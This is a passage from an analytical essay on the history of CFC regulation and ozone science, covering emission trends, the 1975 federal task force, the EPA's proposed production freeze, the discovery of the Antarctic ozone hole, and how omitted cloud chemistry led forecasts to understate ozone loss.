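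| 1980 | 639,838 | 79% |
| 1982 | 599,482 | 74% |
| 1983 | 647,062 | 80% |
| 1987 | 806,776 | 99% |

Policymakers could follow much of this at the time. UNEP had the companies' figures for CFC-11, which showed output falling from 815 million pounds in 1974 to 638.5 million in 1980. Any prediction in 1974 that emissions would triple by 1990 was badly wrong, and the 1980 forecasts also did poorly at first, because output fell another 6 per cent over the next two years. People who wanted controls because of expected growth were also relying on an unstable forecast.

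But alarm about ozone and the controls that followed caused some of the fall. The task force reported that American aerosol sales fell by 5 to 10 per cent in 1974, after growing by 10.5 per cent in 1972. The American aerosol ban came in 1978. In Europe, aerosol use of the two gases was 35 per cent lower than in 1976, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985). These reductions are therefore not evidence that CFC use would have stayed flat if nobody had acted, and most of them could not be repeated.

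The fall in emissions may also have been smaller than the companies first reported. In 1981 the manufacturers' association estimated that annual releases of CFC-12 had dropped from 420,000 tonnes in 1974 to 334,000 in 1980. Rowland and his colleagues, who sampled air from Alaska to southern Chile, could not find this drop. The gas was building up as if releases had peaked in 1978 or 1979 and were still around 400,000 tonnes a year. The association then raised its estimates to an average of 412,000 tonnes a year for 1974 to 1981, which meant that CFC-12 emissions had levelled off but had hardly fallen.

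The gases accumulated even when production was flat. Companies had made about 7.5 million tonnes of the two CFCs by the end of 1974, and they made another 6.7 million in the next ten years. Chlorine carried by organic gases in the lower atmosphere was about 600 parts per trillion in 1900, nearly all of it natural. It reached roughly 1,500 around 1970 and passed 3,000 in the early 1980s, though CFC production was mostly flat over that period. Other industrial gases, such as carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, contributed to the increase.

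Output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 began growing again after 1982, rising by about 6 per cent a year until 1987, close to the rate Rand had expected for the United States. CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, grew even faster, from 104,000 tonnes in 1980 to 226,000 in 1987. Rowland had seen signs of this growth coming. According to the notes to the book The Parrot and the Igloo, about four years after the aerosol ban he showed a New Yorker reporter a news clipping about a company that had put $10 million into a new Freon plant. He took it as evidence that the industry no longer expected further regulation.

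Flat CFC production was a fair reason to feel less urgency between 1975 and 1982, but it depended on one-time cuts in the use of CFCs in aerosols. By 1984 production had risen for two years in a row, and the case for ignoring growth was weak again.

### Why measured loss was a poor trigger

The 1975 task force's figures show why waiting for a measured loss of ozone, as the industry wanted, was a weak rule. The task force estimated that CFCs had so far destroyed 0.5 to 1 per cent of the ozone layer, or possibly 2 per cent. Average ozone would have to fall by 5 to 10 per cent and stay down for several years before anyone could confidently attribute the decline to human activity. On the main estimate, the loss was 5 to 20 times too small to detect.

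Natural changes in ozone made damage from CFCs hard to detect. Ozone over the northern hemisphere seemed to have risen by 5 to 10 per cent between 1955 and 1970, probably for natural reasons, and then fallen by 1 or 2 per cent. A natural rise as large as the first could hide decades of damage from CFCs, while a fall of that size could be mistaken for proof of damage and lead governments to ban CFCs for the wrong reason. The task force noted that a measured decline would still need separate evidence of its cause.

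Under the Academy's 1976 forecast, if emissions stayed constant, ozone loss would take about 80 to 90 years to reach 5 per cent and would never reach 10 per cent. A government that waited for a 10 per cent loss before acting would therefore never act, even if the forecast was right and the public suffered all the harm it predicted.

Damage would also continue to grow after the trigger. The task force calculated that if all releases had stopped in 1975, ozone loss would still have grown to between 1.3 and 3 per cent, roughly three times the loss up to then. After a long period of constant emissions, this further growth would be smaller, because recent releases would make up less of the total. But the eventual loss would always be greater than the loss on the day of discovery.

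Small average ozone losses matter even when daily and seasonal swings are much larger, because the risk of skin cancer depends on how much ultraviolet light a person receives over many years. The task force's middle estimate was that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would cause 6,000 more cases a year of the common skin cancers in the United States, which then had about 300,000. The change in sunlight would be too small for people to notice or for instruments to distinguish from the effects of the weather.

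Measurement became a better guide than the task force expected. Better statistics had lowered the detection threshold by 1981, and scientists could also run a more sensitive test by looking at about 40 kilometres, where models had always predicted the greatest percentage loss. In 1985 Rowland cited two studies that had found a decline of about 3 per cent at that height over the previous decade. This hardly affected total ozone, since most ozone lies much lower. A government that wanted evidence before acting could reasonably have asked for this measurement, and it would have had a first answer by the mid-1980s, much sooner than if it had waited for a clear decline in total ozone.

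### The task force, the lawyers and Rowland

In January 1975 the Council on Environmental Quality and the Federal Council for Science and Technology set up a federal task force, which reported that June. It contrasted CFCs with hazards such as food poisoning, where people see the harm quickly and officials can respond. When harm appears long after its cause, current public concern is a poor measure of the risk. The people who enjoy the product are also mostly different from those it harms. Spray-can users in 1975 would be only some of the people at greatest risk 10 to 40 years later, and almost none of those at risk after a century. The harm may already be large by the time anyone can measure it, and it would continue after the releases stopped.

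The task force concluded that once officials are reasonably sure effects will occur, they should treat them "as if they were occurring today". But it urged great caution in acting on hypotheses that had little support. For CFCs, several scientists had independently calculated ozone losses that agreed within a factor of two. The task force thought better calculations would probably not change its conclusion, because even the most optimistic estimates gave cause for concern.

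That judgement held up fairly well. By the task force's middle estimate, the 2 to 4 per cent ozone loss that the Academy forecast in 1984 would cause 12,000 to 24,000 more cases of the common skin cancers in the United States each year, about 1 per cent of them fatal. Those cases are hard to dismiss as a cause for concern, though people can disagree about how much society should pay to prevent them.

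The task force also said its case would be weaker if scientists found a large natural process that removed chlorine, or natural sources that put far more chlorine into the stratosphere than CFCs did. Ten years later, scientists had found neither. Rowland reported that research had confirmed that sunlight in the stratosphere is the main thing that destroys CFCs, and that methyl chloride, the main natural source, supplied only about a fifth of the chlorine in organic gases.

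The task force recommended that agencies start writing rules if the Academy confirmed its assessment, with restrictions possible by January 1978. The restrictions would have allowed CFC-11 and CFC-12 only for refilling existing cooling equipment and for uses that did not release the gas into the air, which made them much broader than the later aerosol ban. The schedule left two and a half years for research and for industry to adjust, so even early supporters of action accepted some delay.

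Environmental lawyers wanted to move faster. In the autumn of 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban all CFC aerosols immediately, and in May 1975 it sued to force a decision. The commission rejected the petition that July. Schulz (1975), writing for environmental lawyers in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, praised the task force's reasoning but thought its timetable contradicted it. He saw no reason for agencies to wait for the Academy, which was only reviewing existing research, as the task force had already done. He suspected the timetable was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act immediately and others that wanted proof of harm.

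Schulz's logic is persuasive, though a second opinion from an independent body can be worth a year's delay when the first came from the government's own agencies. A second opinion also had practical value in court. The industry had answered the task force by saying that CFCs should be presumed innocent until proven guilty, and some judges reasoned similarly. In January 1975 a federal appeals court rejected the EPA's limits on lead in petrol because it thought the only convincing proof of future harm was harm that had already happened. The court later withdrew that opinion, and other courts gave agencies more freedom, but Schulz doubted that a CFC ban would survive a legal challenge.

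He thought judges were wrong to use science's standard of proof. Scientists can leave a question open indefinitely, but a court or an agency has to decide, and leaving a product on sale is also a decision. Congress eased the problem for CFCs in 1977 when, as Rabin explains, it amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to study the ozone question and regulate unreasonably dangerous effects on the stratosphere.

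In a 1986 New Yorker interview, Rowland asked what use it was to develop a science that could make predictions if people would only "stand around and wait for them to come true" (quoted in RealClimate's *Sherwood Rowland, CFCs, ozone depletion and the public role of scientists*, 2012). This is a stronger argument against waiting until ozone loss had been measured than against a short pause to improve the prediction, since in 1976 nobody knew whether the eventual loss would be 2 per cent or 20.

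Rowland's campaigning hurt his standing among other scientists. New Statesman (2012) reports that almost no university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade. James Lovelock, the British scientist who first found CFC-11 in the air, thought Rowland and Molina's zeal for a ban was "missionary" and called for some British caution. The magazine also partly blames Rowland for the slow progress towards a ban, because in 1976 he announced results that weakened the case against CFCs before checking them thoroughly. That seems too harsh, since American agencies proposed their aerosol rules the same autumn, and people have more reason to trust a campaigner who publishes evidence against his own position.

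### The EPA's production freeze

By 1980 the EPA wanted to extend CFC controls beyond aerosols. In April its deputy administrator, Barbara Blum, told a meeting of governments in Oslo that the United States would propose holding CFC production at the 1979 level, about 551 million pounds (250,000 tonnes) a year. She said that no country could solve the problem alone, however severe its controls, and called for rapid, parallel action by all producers (Blum 1980, *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*).

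The EPA's formal notice followed in October. Rabin, who had worked at the agency until that year, describes three options: wait-and-see, no growth, and substantial reductions. The EPA rejected wait-and-see partly because of the message it would send abroad. It also decided against substantial reductions for the time being, because foreign governments might conclude that the United States had dealt with the problem for them. It preferred an immediate freeze, with cuts to follow once other producing countries took similar steps.

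The EPA estimated that a 70 per cent cut by the United States alone would lower the eventual ozone loss only from 32 to 26 per cent. The later revisions do not change the proportion of the loss that the cut would prevent. If CFCs were only a third as damaging, the loss would be about 11 per cent without the cut and 9 per cent with it. The need for an international agreement was therefore as well established as the danger of ozone loss.

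The EPA planned to enforce the freeze with tradable permits. It would set a total based on the chlorine content of the gases, issue permits up to that amount, and let users buy and sell them. Firms would replace CFCs where that was cheap and buy permits where it was not. Rand estimated that fixed technical standards would cost about twice as much for the same reduction. Rabin also liked that the agency could change the total when the science or the diplomacy changed, without rewriting standards for each product.

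### How strict the controls should be

A government can know that CFCs destroy ozone without knowing how much to spend on preventing it. Rabin thought it would be bold to claim that the right target was a loss of 2 per cent rather than 5 or 8 per cent. The finding that CFCs destroy ozone cannot settle the choice, because taken alone it is a reason against using any CFCs, even in hospital refrigerators.

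The growth example has the same limit. When k falls to a third, each tonne of CFCs does a third as much damage, even after emissions triple. Growth brings the total loss back to its previous level, but a government deciding whether to replace one tonne of CFC in a foam factory needs to know the damage from that tonne. If harm is proportional to ozone loss, the lower forecast should cut what the government is willing to pay for the replacement by two-thirds.

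The task force, however, expected ultraviolet light and skin cancer to rise more than in proportion to ozone losses. If so, each extra tonne does more damage when the total is already high, and growth restores part of the case for expensive controls as well. The size of that part depends on the ozone forecasts, which kept changing.

A freeze avoided most of this difficulty, because the EPA could call for emissions to stop growing while it learned more without first choosing an acceptable level of ozone loss. The measure was modest, since emissions at the 1979 rate were several times what the atmosphere could break down and the gases would have kept accumulating for decades. It was also easy to defend across the whole range of forecasts, as long as the cost of holding production steady stayed reasonable.

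In Oslo the EPA's Blum argued for a freeze by stressing the Academy's latest forecast, a 16 per cent loss of ozone that would let through 44 per cent more harmful ultraviolet light and cause hundreds of thousands of extra skin cancers. She could have based much of her case on the lifetime of the gases and the growth in their use. Because she relied so heavily on the highest forecast the Academy ever published, the freeze looked less necessary when that forecast began to fall the following year.

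## The ozone hole and what the models had left out

People who favoured waiting could reasonably see the falling forecasts of 1979 to 1984 as progress. Chemists had replaced rough measurements with better ones, so the newest estimate was presumably the most accurate, and the lull in US regulation seemed to have spared the country some expensive rules against an exaggerated danger. Supporters of controls doubted that the forecasts had settled, but they could not show that the new figures were too low. In May 1985, three British scientists reported a loss of ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted, because the modellers had left out the chemistry that caused it.

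### The readings from Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured total ozone at its Halley Bay station, 76 degrees south, since 1957. In October 1975, early spring in the southern hemisphere, ozone above the station was still about 300 Dobson units. The October figure first fell below 200 in 1983 and was below 200 again in 1984, a loss of about a third in less than ten years.

*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) argued that the losses probably had a chemical cause, because the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed. It suggested that extreme cold made Antarctic air unusually sensitive to the growing amount of chlorine. It also criticised how people used the forecasts. Modellers had used one-dimensional models set up for 30 degrees north to conclude that ozone changes would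 stay small for at least another decade, and others had accepted these results by default as estimates for the whole world.

Antarctic stations that used spectrophotometers, the standard instrument for measuring ozone, recorded around 300 Dobson units in spring in the 1950s, much the same as in the 1970s. The Dumont d'Urville station recorded only 110 to 120 units in September and October 1958, which seemed to clear CFCs of blame because the world had released very little of them by then. But NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, explains that this station used photographic plates. The stations with spectrophotometers recorded nothing so low that year.

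### How a satellite confirmed the hole

RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, reports that NASA's software flagged the low ozone readings as suspect but did not discard them, contrary to a popular version of the story. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had measured ozone around the world since late 1978. The software flagged any value below 180 units because nobody had ever seen one below 200 and the calibration did not extend that far. When NASA's team began processing the October 1983 data in August 1984, it noticed a large increase in flagged values. It compared them with the only Antarctic readings it could get quickly, which came from the South Pole station and were about 300 units. This comparison made the satellite look wrong, but the error was in the station's readings, because its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument. They reported the mistake only in 1986.

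By December 1984 the NASA team trusted its data enough to offer a paper for a conference the following August, but Farman and colleagues published first. The satellite record then confirmed the Halley Bay readings and showed that the loss covered a whole region around the pole. Between 1979 and 1985 the lowest October values fell by 40 per cent, and ozone in the surrounding ring of higher values fell by 20 per cent.

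These events count against waiting until instruments had measured a loss. The fall of a third was many times larger than the 2 to 4 per cent that UNEP's committee thought the world network could detect. Yet the October 1983 readings took 19 months to appear in print, and scientists did not settle the cause until 1987. Bad luck with one instrument caused some of the delay. But Japanese scientists had also recorded low ozone at their Syowa station in 1982, and few people noticed when they published the results in December 1984. In a British Library interview that a reader quoted on RealClimate, Farman described a "huge gulf" between the people who wrote papers and the people who made observations.

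### Chlorine chemistry on polar clouds

Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere normally sits in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrochloric acid (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). As gases, they react with each other very slowly. On a surface they react quickly:

ClONO₂ + HCl → HNO₃ + Cl₂

This is an example of heterogeneous chemistry, meaning reactions on the surfaces of cloud or aerosol particles. In the Antarctic winter, strong winds circle the pole and isolate the air inside, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the two harmless compounds into chlorine gas (Cl₂). When the sun returns in spring, its light splits this gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the cloud particles, so the air contains little nitrogen dioxide to bind the chlorine again.

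The usual ozone-destroying cycle also needs free oxygen atoms, and the low spring sun produces few of them in the lower stratosphere. Other reactions get round this. Chlorine monoxide can react with bromine monoxide:

ClO + BrO → Cl + Br + O₂

Two molecules of chlorine monoxide can also join together, and sunlight then breaks up the pair and frees both chlorine atoms. Either way, the chlorine can attack ozone again without the chlorine monoxide first reacting with a free oxygen atom.

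In *Establishing a science-into-policy process for tropospheric ozone assessment*, Derwent, Parrish and Faloona (2023) credit three papers from 1986 to 1988 with the explanation that scientists came to accept. Farman and colleagues had correctly identified chlorine as the cause but proposed a different mechanism, in which it acted mainly by changing the balance between two nitrogen oxides.

At first, scientists seriously considered two explanations for the ozone hole besides chlorine. Some thought that ozone-poor air was rising from the lower atmosphere, and others suspected the solar cycle. In 1987 NASA sent research aircraft to Antarctica to find the cause. According to RealClimate, the flights provided definitive evidence for the chlorine theory, including details of the reactions on clouds. Solomon, who had proposed the cloud mechanism with colleagues in 1986, counts the large amounts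 of chlorine monoxide over Antarctica among the signs that CFCs were the main cause (Solomon 1999). In air rising from below, most of the CFCs would still have been intact, and intact CFCs do not attack ozone.

### What "exceeded all predictions" means

The ozone hole exceeded all predictions, as people often say, but the predictions were of a different quantity. The hole was a loss over one region for part of the year, whereas the official forecasts gave a global average, usually for a steady state many decades ahead. None of the models behind those forecasts contained a hole.

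Johnston and colleagues had nearly finished their chapter of the 1985 international assessment when the Halley Bay paper appeared. One of their two-dimensional models, which included latitude as well as height, gave a loss of 2 to 3 per cent over the South Pole by the mid-1980s. This is the closest comparison with the losses Farman and colleagues had found, which were 5 to 30 per cent, depending on the season. The hole then got deeper. In their 1988 review of the world's ozone measurements as the Ozone Trends Panel, Watson, Albritton and colleagues reported springtime losses of more than 50 per cent in total ozone and 95 per cent at some heights between 15 and 20 kilometres.

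Even so, the effect on the global average was small. The area south of 60 degrees covers about 6.7 per cent of the Earth's surface. Suppose that half the ozone disappeared over all of it for two months each year, and that it normally held about as much ozone as the global average. The loss in the global yearly average would be

0.067 × 0.5 × 2/12 = 0.0056,

or a little under 0.6 per cent. The Academy's 1984 forecast of 2 to 4 per cent could therefore still have been right as a global average. But the modellers had clearly missed a process that could destroy half the ozone in a column of air within weeks.

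Some modellers had correctly expected larger ozone losses near the poles, but for a reason that had little to do with the ozone hole. Johnston and colleagues reported that, with emissions held at the 1980 rate, two-dimensional models gave an eventual loss of about 14 per cent near the poles, 9 per cent in temperate zones and 4 per cent in the tropics. In those models, chlorine destroyed ozone at around 40 kilometres, and the depleted air then sank towards the poles. In the actual hole, most of the destruction took place much lower, over Antarctica itself.

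Missing chemistry mattered especially in the lower stratosphere, because low forecasts of total ozone loss depended on what happened there. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) reported a calculation by Donald Wuebbles of the Livermore laboratory that gave a total loss of only 2 per cent, the net result of a 30 per cent loss in the upper stratosphere and a 10 per cent gain lower down, where there is more ozone. If x is the share of ozone in the upper part, then −0.3x + 0.1(1 − x) = −0.02, so x = 0.3. Without the gain lower down, the total loss would have been 0.3 × 30, or 9 per cent. A reassuringly small total could be the difference between two large changes, and modellers were least sure of their chemistry where they expected the gain.

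### Losses over the northern middle latitudes

The hole affected a region where almost nobody lives, but the panel also found ozone losses in the northern hemisphere, where they concerned far more people. More than 100 scientists had reanalysed nearly all the satellite and ground-based ozone data, instead of just reviewing published papers. After allowing for the solar cycle and a natural wind cycle of about two years, they found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent between 1969 and 1986. In winter the fall was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, about three times the 0.8 to 2.0 per cent that the models gave.

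The panel judged the models less harshly than this comparison suggests. It found them broadly consistent with the measurements, except in winter at middle and high latitudes, and said that CFCs and other gases might explain all or part of the decline. At 40 kilometres, where gas-phase chlorine chemistry matters most, the models did quite well.

| Ozone change | Model result | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
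| South polar total ozone by the mid-1980s | 2–3% loss | 5–30% loss, depending on season |
| Northern middle latitudes in winter, 1969–86 | 0.8–2.0% loss | 2.3–6.2% loss |
| Near 40 km, 1979–85 | 5–12% loss | 3% loss by satellite, 9% from the ground |

Solomon later put the ozone loss near 40 kilometres at about 10 per cent, as scientists had predicted. The decade of laboratory work had given chemists a fairly good understanding of the reactions in their models. The largest errors appeared at heights and in seasons where other processes mattered.

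The panel also corrected an overestimate of ozone loss. NASA's Donald Heath had told the Los Angeles Times that his satellite instrument showed ozone falling by about 1.5 per cent a year over the latitudes of the United States. The panel found that reports of large global losses based on these satellite data were wrong, because they relied on unjustified assumptions about how quickly a plate in the instruments had degraded. The corrected data showed a total fall of 2 to 3 per cent over seven years. The sun had weakened over that period, which could explain 0.7 to 2 percentage points of the fall. Anyone who had demanded drastic action because of the original satellite figures would have been relying on a faulty measurement.

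The corrected measurements made the 1984 forecast look too low. By 1986 the northern middle latitudes had already lost roughly as much ozone as the Academy had expected the whole world to lose eventually. The comparison is not exact, since middle latitudes lose more than the tropics. But CFC concentrations were still far from steady state, and the losses continued. According to a history by the WMO, the UN's weather agency, the 1991 assessment found ozone declining year-round everywhere except over the tropics. Scientists later suspected that heterogeneous reactions had also contributed to the unexpectedly large losses at middle latitudes.

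### Negative learning

New technical information usually brings scientists closer to the truth, but it can also lead them further from it over time. The climate researchers Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster call this negative learning. They count the ozone forecasts as an example, along with past estimates of the stability of the West Antarctic ice sheet and some projections of population and energy use. In each case they blame structural error, meaning that the model lacked something important and adjusting its existing numbers could not fix it.

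In *Learning about ozone depletion*, Crutzen and Oppenheimer (2008) used the chemistry of ozone to show how scientific learning can mislead policymakers. They thought the danger was greatest when scientists combine limited observations with a simplified model of a complex system. The ozone forecasts fit that description, since most came from one-dimensional models and scientists had few measurements from the polar regions or the lower stratosphere. Crutzen was criticizing his own field, having shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone.

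A little algebra shows how the problem arises. Let the true loss be

D = G + H,

where G is the loss from reactions in the model and H is the effect of everything left out. Laboratory work improves the estimate of G. If one set of measurements leaves a standard error of σ, then n equally good and independent sets reduce it to σ/√n. The error from leaving out H does not shrink at all, so the true answer ends up H√n/σ standard errors away from the forecast.

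Suppose, for illustration, that G is 3 per cent, H is 4 and σ is 4, so the true loss is 7 per cent. After one set of measurements the forecast is 3 plus or minus 4 per cent, a range that just includes the true loss. After 16 sets it is 3 plus or minus 1, and a loss of 7 per cent looks practically impossible. Every new measurement is accurate, but each makes the forecaster more confident in a total that is wrong because it omits H.

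Something similar may have happened in 1985, when Stolarski and Douglass discarded the model runs that disagreed with measurements of three gases at 25 kilometres. The original 329 runs had a mean ozone loss of 6.2 per cent and a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The 125 remaining runs had a mean of 3.0 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The two sets of figures assumed CFC emissions that differed by no more than about 10 per cent, far too little to explain such a drop.

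This screening was good practice, because forecasts from a model that misrepresents the present atmosphere deserve less trust. Johnston and colleagues wanted to give the method top priority. But all 329 runs left out reactions on polar clouds, so the screening could only select the best of a set of incomplete simulations. It lowered the top of the one-standard-deviation range from nearly 12 per cent to about 5 per cent in the same year that the ozone hole became public.

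Leaving a reaction out of a model amounts to setting its rate at zero with no margin of error, so a missing process is more like a wrong number than it first appears. Chemists knew that surfaces could speed up some reactions, but they assumed that this happened too slowly in the stratosphere to matter. They spent years refining the rates of the gas reactions, and reconsidered the surface reactions only when the ozone hole forced them to.

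Nobody can say exactly how far off the 1984 forecast was, because governments cut CFCs long before ozone could reach the steady state it described. The 1979 forecast was not clearly better. It predicted more ozone loss, but it came from the same kind of model and also left out the cloud reactions. The evidence does show that the falling forecasts were a poor measure of progress. By 1984 chemists knew more about the reactions they had been studying, but their estimate of the total danger had probably become too low, and its published range was certainly too narrow.

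Policymakers and the public could not tell the difference. The Los Angeles Times reported that the low estimates had made CFCs seem a "non-issue", and Wuebbles thought they had given people a false sense of security. Oppenheimer and his colleagues think the low forecasts helped governments justify waiting, although falling emissions, industry opposition and the lack of a measured decline in total ozone also contributed.

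### A simulation of learning from the wrong model

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster studied the problem more formally by simulating it with DICE, a model of the climate and the economy. The simulated observer does not know the climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The observer starts with a range of possible values and narrows it every decade from 2000 to 2040 using Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to values that fit the latest temperatures.

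The simulated world contains a process that the observer's model lacks. Once warming passes one degree, this process gradually starts to alter the radiative forcing, the extra heating from greenhouse gases:

F*(t) = F(t) + αF*(t − 1)

Here F is the forcing the observer expects in a given decade, F* is the true forcing, and α sets the strength of the feedback. If F stays constant, F* settles at F/(1 − α). The eventual warming is then about 40 per cent higher than the observer's model would give if α is 0.3, and about 30 per cent lower if α is −0.5.

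When the missing feedback adds warming, the observer sees higher temperatures than expected and attributes them to a high climate sensitivity. Whether the true sensitivity is 1.5, 3 or 5 degrees, the observer's range narrows around a value that is too high. Even with this overestimate, the temperature forecasts are too low, because a higher sensitivity does not produce the same pattern of warming over time as the missing feedback.

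Whether the observer is learning depends on the test. In an example with a true sensitivity of 3 degrees, forecasts of the temperature in 2150 improve between 2000 and 2080, although they remain far from the true value. This test favours later forecasts because they are made closer to 2150. Forecasts made 100 years ahead are a fairer test, and they get worse over the same period despite the additional decades of data, so the observer's knowledge deteriorates by this test.

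The researchers also calculated the expected loss if the mistake were not discovered until 2100. It is about $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars if a hidden warming feedback leads society to cut emissions too little, but only about $10 billion if a hidden cooling feedback leads it to cut too much.

These amounts are for climate change and depend on the assumptions in DICE, so they don't carry over to CFCs. The researchers put the error into the simulation themselves, so the simulation cannot show how often real models have this fault. But it does show that a perfectly logical observer with good data can grow more confident and less accurate at the same time. More research of the same kind would not have corrected the observer's error, because the observer needed a reason to suspect the model itself.

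### What forecasters had said about missing chemistry

Scientists had given such a reason several times. The Academy had cautioned about unknown reactions in 1976 and about further surprises in 1982, and Resources listed "yet unknown chemical reactions" among the main sources of doubt. When the American estimate reached 16.5 per cent, a British government report argued that scientists understood ozone loss too poorly for such figures to mean much, according to Jacobs.

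Johnston and colleagues came closest to identifying what the models had missed. They listed several omitted reactions, including the one between chlorine nitrate and hydrochloric acid that helps to cause the ozone hole. They knew that this reaction ran quickly on the walls of laboratory equipment and thought it might also run on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere. But they had no reliable rates for it, so they could not say how much it would change the forecast. They wrote that the uncertainty from unknown factors "cannot be quantified".

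The same chapter was more hopeful elsewhere. Its introduction suggested that modellers were now less likely to have overlooked an important reaction, and its authors thought the known uncertainties might amount to as little as a factor of four. They gave the Halley Bay results a single paragraph, noting them "with great interest" but finding it too early to say more. That was fair, since the paper had only just come out, but it meant that the most important evidence against the models had no effect on the forecast.

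These warnings were honest but hard to use, because a minister could compare 16.5 per cent with 3 per cent but could hardly put a number on a warning about surprises. One crude remedy was to look at how much past forecasts had changed. The Livermore laboratory's estimates of ozone loss for the same CFC emissions had ranged from 4 to 19 per cent over ten years, so a sensible reader in 1984 might have treated anything in that range as possible. This would not have predicted a hole over Antarctica, but it would have kept readers from treating 2 to 4 per cent as a limit on the damage.

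Rowland thought the hole revealed a flaw in the models themselves more than in any particular estimate. He told the Los Angeles Times in 1986 that none of the models showed the hole because "the chemistry's not there".

### Could missing chemistry have reduced the loss?

Defenders of waiting can fairly reply that before 1985 nobody knew whether the missing chemistry would make the true loss larger or smaller. It made the loss larger, but that result alone does not show that a government chose badly by waiting.

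Adding chlorine nitrate to the models in 1976 cut the predicted ozone loss by almost half. Including other missing factors also tended to reduce it. Many forecasts considered CFCs alone, although methane and carbon dioxide were also increasing, and both tend to raise total ozone. Johnston and colleagues found that when one-dimensional models included these gases and nitrous oxide, with CFC releases at about 80 per cent of the rate at the time, the results ranged from a 3.5 per cent loss to a slight gain. Even one of the surface reactions on their list would have turned chlorine monoxide back into hydrochloric acid, which does not destroy ozone.

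The people who had trusted the highest forecasts knew no more about the cloud reactions than anyone else, so the ozone hole does not vindicate them. If a missing reaction had instead cut the true loss to 1 per cent, the same argument about structural error would have applied to them.

But uncertainty in both directions does not cancel out. Starting from a forecast of 3 per cent, the loss could turn out at most 3 points smaller unless ozone increased, while it could be much more than 3 points larger. Suppose that missing chemistry was equally likely to multiply or divide the forecast loss D by a factor f. The average of the two outcomes is

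D(f + 1/f)/2.

If the forecast loss, D, is 3 per cent and is equally likely to be too low or too high by a factor, f, of 3, the actual loss would be either 9 per cent or 1 per cent. The expected loss is therefore 5 per cent, two-thirds higher than the forecast.

This result assumes that errors multiply the loss, which seems reasonable for reactions that change how efficiently chlorine destroys ozone. If errors added or subtracted equal amounts, the average would stay at 3 per cent. Model runs by Stolarski and Douglass offer some support for the assumption that errors multiply. At 1985 emissions, the recommended reaction rates gave a loss of 5.0 per cent, while varying all the inputs gave a mean of 6.2 per cent. At 3.5 times those emissions, the recommended rates gave a loss of 40 per cent and varying the inputs gave a mean of 31 per cent, so uncertainty did not always raise the expected loss.

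If skin cancer rises more than in proportion to ozone loss, as the 1975 task force expected, a 9 per cent loss would cause more than nine times the harm of a 1 per cent loss. A government that underestimated the danger also could not remove the extra CFCs from the air, while one that overestimated it could relax its rules, although it could not recover the money companies had already spent on replacing CFCs.

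## How much damage the delay caused

Nobody can take CFCs back out of the air, so one way to measure the damage from delay is to calculate how much less chlorine the stratosphere would have held if controls had come sooner. *A pro-active stratospheric ozone protection scenario* (Ha-Duong, Mégie and Hauglustaine, 2003) attempts this calculation. In its earlier-action scenario, chlorine stays below the level it had reached when scientists discovered the ozone hole, industry still uses some CFCs, and the extra cost is moderate. A hole might still have formed, because ozone over Halley Bay had been falling for years before anyone reported it.

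Calculating the damage caused by the delay requires separating the effects of three groups of CFCs: those released before Molina and Rowland's warning in 1974, those released while governments delayed, and those that the eventual controls kept out of the air. No later policy could have prevented the damage from the first group. The third group would have done by far the most damage, and that prevented damage is easy to mistake for damage caused by the delay.

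### Replacing CFCs from 1975

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) asked what would have happened if the whole world had started replacing CFCs in 1975.

| Use | Assumed change | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 97% less CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 1975 |
| Open-cell foam | CFC-11 almost entirely replaced | 1975 or soon after |
| Closed-cell insulating foam | CFC use halved | 1975 |
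| Refrigerants | 20% of CFC-12 replaced by HCFC-22 | 1980 |
| CFC-113 solvent | all use ended | 1975 |
| Remaining CFC-11 and CFC-12 | production cut by a quarter through better servicing | 1975 |

HCFC-22 is a related gas that mostly breaks down in the lower atmosphere and does about 3 per cent as much damage to ozone per tonne as CFC-11. Where the scenario has no substitute, industry keeps using CFCs until the Montreal Protocol's cuts take effect.

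In 1980 companies reported using 350,000 tonnes of CFCs in sprays and open foams and 290,000 tonnes in refrigeration and closed foams. Cutting the first amount by 97 per cent, and then saving a quarter of all remaining use through better servicing, would leave about 225,000 tonnes, 65 per cent less than the 640,000 tonnes reported. The substitutions in closed foams and refrigerators would reduce the total further.

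To calculate the effect on the atmosphere, Willi and colleagues started in 1950 and divided each year's production by use. Sprays and open foams release their gas within the year, refrigerators over a longer period and closed-cell foams over decades. The researchers adjusted the release rates until the model matched the concentrations that scientists had measured in the air. They then reran it with the lower production figures and converted the results into a standard index, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC):

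EESC = Σ fᵢ(nᵢ + αbᵢ)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the concentration of gas i, nᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms in each molecule, fᵢ is the share of the gas that has broken down in that part of the stratosphere, and α is how much more effectively bromine destroys ozone than chlorine does. The share fᵢ is larger near the poles, where the air has spent about five years in the stratosphere, than at middle latitudes, where it has spent about three.

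| Effect of replacing CFCs from 1975 | Middle latitudes | Polar regions |
|---|---|---|
| Peak EESC, compared with the actual peak | about 20% lower | about 30% lower |
| Year in which actual EESC reached the scenario's peak | 1987 | about 1985 |
| Return to the recovery level | about 20 years sooner | about 25 years sooner |

Without the delay, the peak would have been lower but would have come at about the same time, because the gases last so long and old equipment releases them slowly. Global ozone loss would have stayed well below 5 per cent, the highest loss on record.

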